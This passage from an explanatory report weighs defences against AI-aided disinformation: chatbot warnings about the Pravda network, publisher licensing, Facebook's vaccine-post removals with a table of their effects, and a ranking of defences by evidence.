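Warning users that the evidence is thin would preserve the useful answers, but chatbots give such warnings inconsistently, as Guerra and colleagues showed with their hoaxes. Alyukov and colleagues looked at 30 answers that cited the Pravda network without using it to support a false claim. About two thirds cautioned users that the claims were unverified or linked them to known disinformation, but the rest presented the network's stories among "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

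Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines pass warnings about data voids on to chatbots. This would work only if the search engine could recognise a void, and Google's warnings were rare and inconsistent before they disappeared in 2024. Full Fact wants the law to require AI systems to state their sources and how uncertain they are, especially on health, politics and finance. Users would then see when an answer rested on one unknown website, but some would still believe it, and neither Guerra nor Alyukov's team measured how many.

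Licensing deals address a different problem, which is that many reliable publishers block AI crawlers. OpenAI, for example, signed deals with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023. Access to current reports makes chatbots much more accurate, but Suzgun and colleagues' test suggests that chatbots without access to one large publisher can usually find the same facts elsewhere.

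A licence should therefore be most valuable when it covers the only outlet that has reported a story. But AI companies have more reason to sign deals with large publishers, whose archives can help answer far more questions, than with a weekly paper that serves 4,000 people. A collective licence for hundreds of small papers could cost less to negotiate than a separate deal with each one. To learn whether licences, warnings or source rules make people harder to deceive, a company would have to switch them on for some users and not others, then ask both groups what they believe.

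### When Facebook removed falsehoods instead

Platforms can also delete false posts, which should protect people even where nobody supplies reliable news. In *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*, Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022) studied what happened after Facebook started removing vaccine misinformation in late 2020. They collected about a million posts from 488 public pages and groups, used activity before the policy to project activity without it, and compared this with actual activity up to February 2022.

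| Anti-vaccine content compared with the projection | Pages | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | down 51% | down 63% |
| Reactions, comments and shares | down 37% | up 52% |
| Engagement per post (calculated from the rows above) | about 1.3 times | about 4.1 times |

Facebook removed more than half of the posts, but people engaged more with those that remained. Engagement on pages was lower on average, but it repeatedly returned to the projected level. Administrators linked to one another's pages, so followers who lost one could find another. The remaining posts also became more misleading in some ways. For example, a much larger share than projected were about severe side effects and deaths.

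The policy also reduced reliable information, as posts on pro-vaccine pages fell by 26%. Deleting accurate posts by mistake could do more harm where trustworthy sources are already scarce.

The projection is the weakest part of the study. Countries began vaccinating people against COVID-19 just after Facebook changed its policy, and interest in vaccines would have risen whatever the company did. Engagement in pro-vaccine groups also rose well above the projection for several months in 2021. Without the removals, engagement with anti-vaccine posts might have been even higher. The study is good evidence that removing posts did not end people's interest in them, but weaker evidence that it increased that interest. Broniatowski and colleagues had to assume such an increase for their simulation to match the data.

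The effects of removing false information and adding reliable information both depend on what people want to read. Deleting a false post does little if its readers look for another, and a free newspaper does little if nobody opens it. AI makes removal harder because an operator can replace a deleted article in seconds. Reporting is still slow, since covering a council meeting, for example, takes a reporter an evening.

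### Ranking the defences by evidence

There is much stronger evidence that these defences increase people's knowledge than that they reduce the effect of AI-generated disinformation. The table lists the defence with the best evidence first.

| Defence | Does it raise knowledge? | Does it weaken AI-made deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting people to follow news or fact-checks | Yes, in randomised trials in several countries | Possibly: in some trials people judged true and false stories better, but the trials did not isolate AI-made ones |
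| Filling data voids | Plausible, but evidence is indirect | Plausible: chatbots cited propaganda less on well-covered claims |
| Changing chatbots' sources and warnings | Web access makes answers more accurate | Untested on users' beliefs |
| Subsidising local news | It produces more stories, with little evidence on what people learn | Only comparisons of places with and without local media |
| Payment laws | They fund reporting but can provoke a block | No good evidence, and a block could make things worse |

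Free subscriptions without any encouragement are hard to place in this order, because there is good evidence that American adults ignore them and that French students do not. Following the news comes first because people's knowledge improved once they actually did it. *News Informs and Boosts Discernment* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) found the same link outside an experiment. People in France and Germany who used more news learned more about current affairs over time.

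Subsidies rank low because governments have not measured the right things, but they may matter more than their rank suggests. Encouraging people to read the local paper, licensing its articles to a chatbot and putting its reports at the top of search results all require a local paper that still has reporters. Where the last local paper has closed, a subsidy for a new outlet may have to come first, though the Canadian scheme struggled most in those places.
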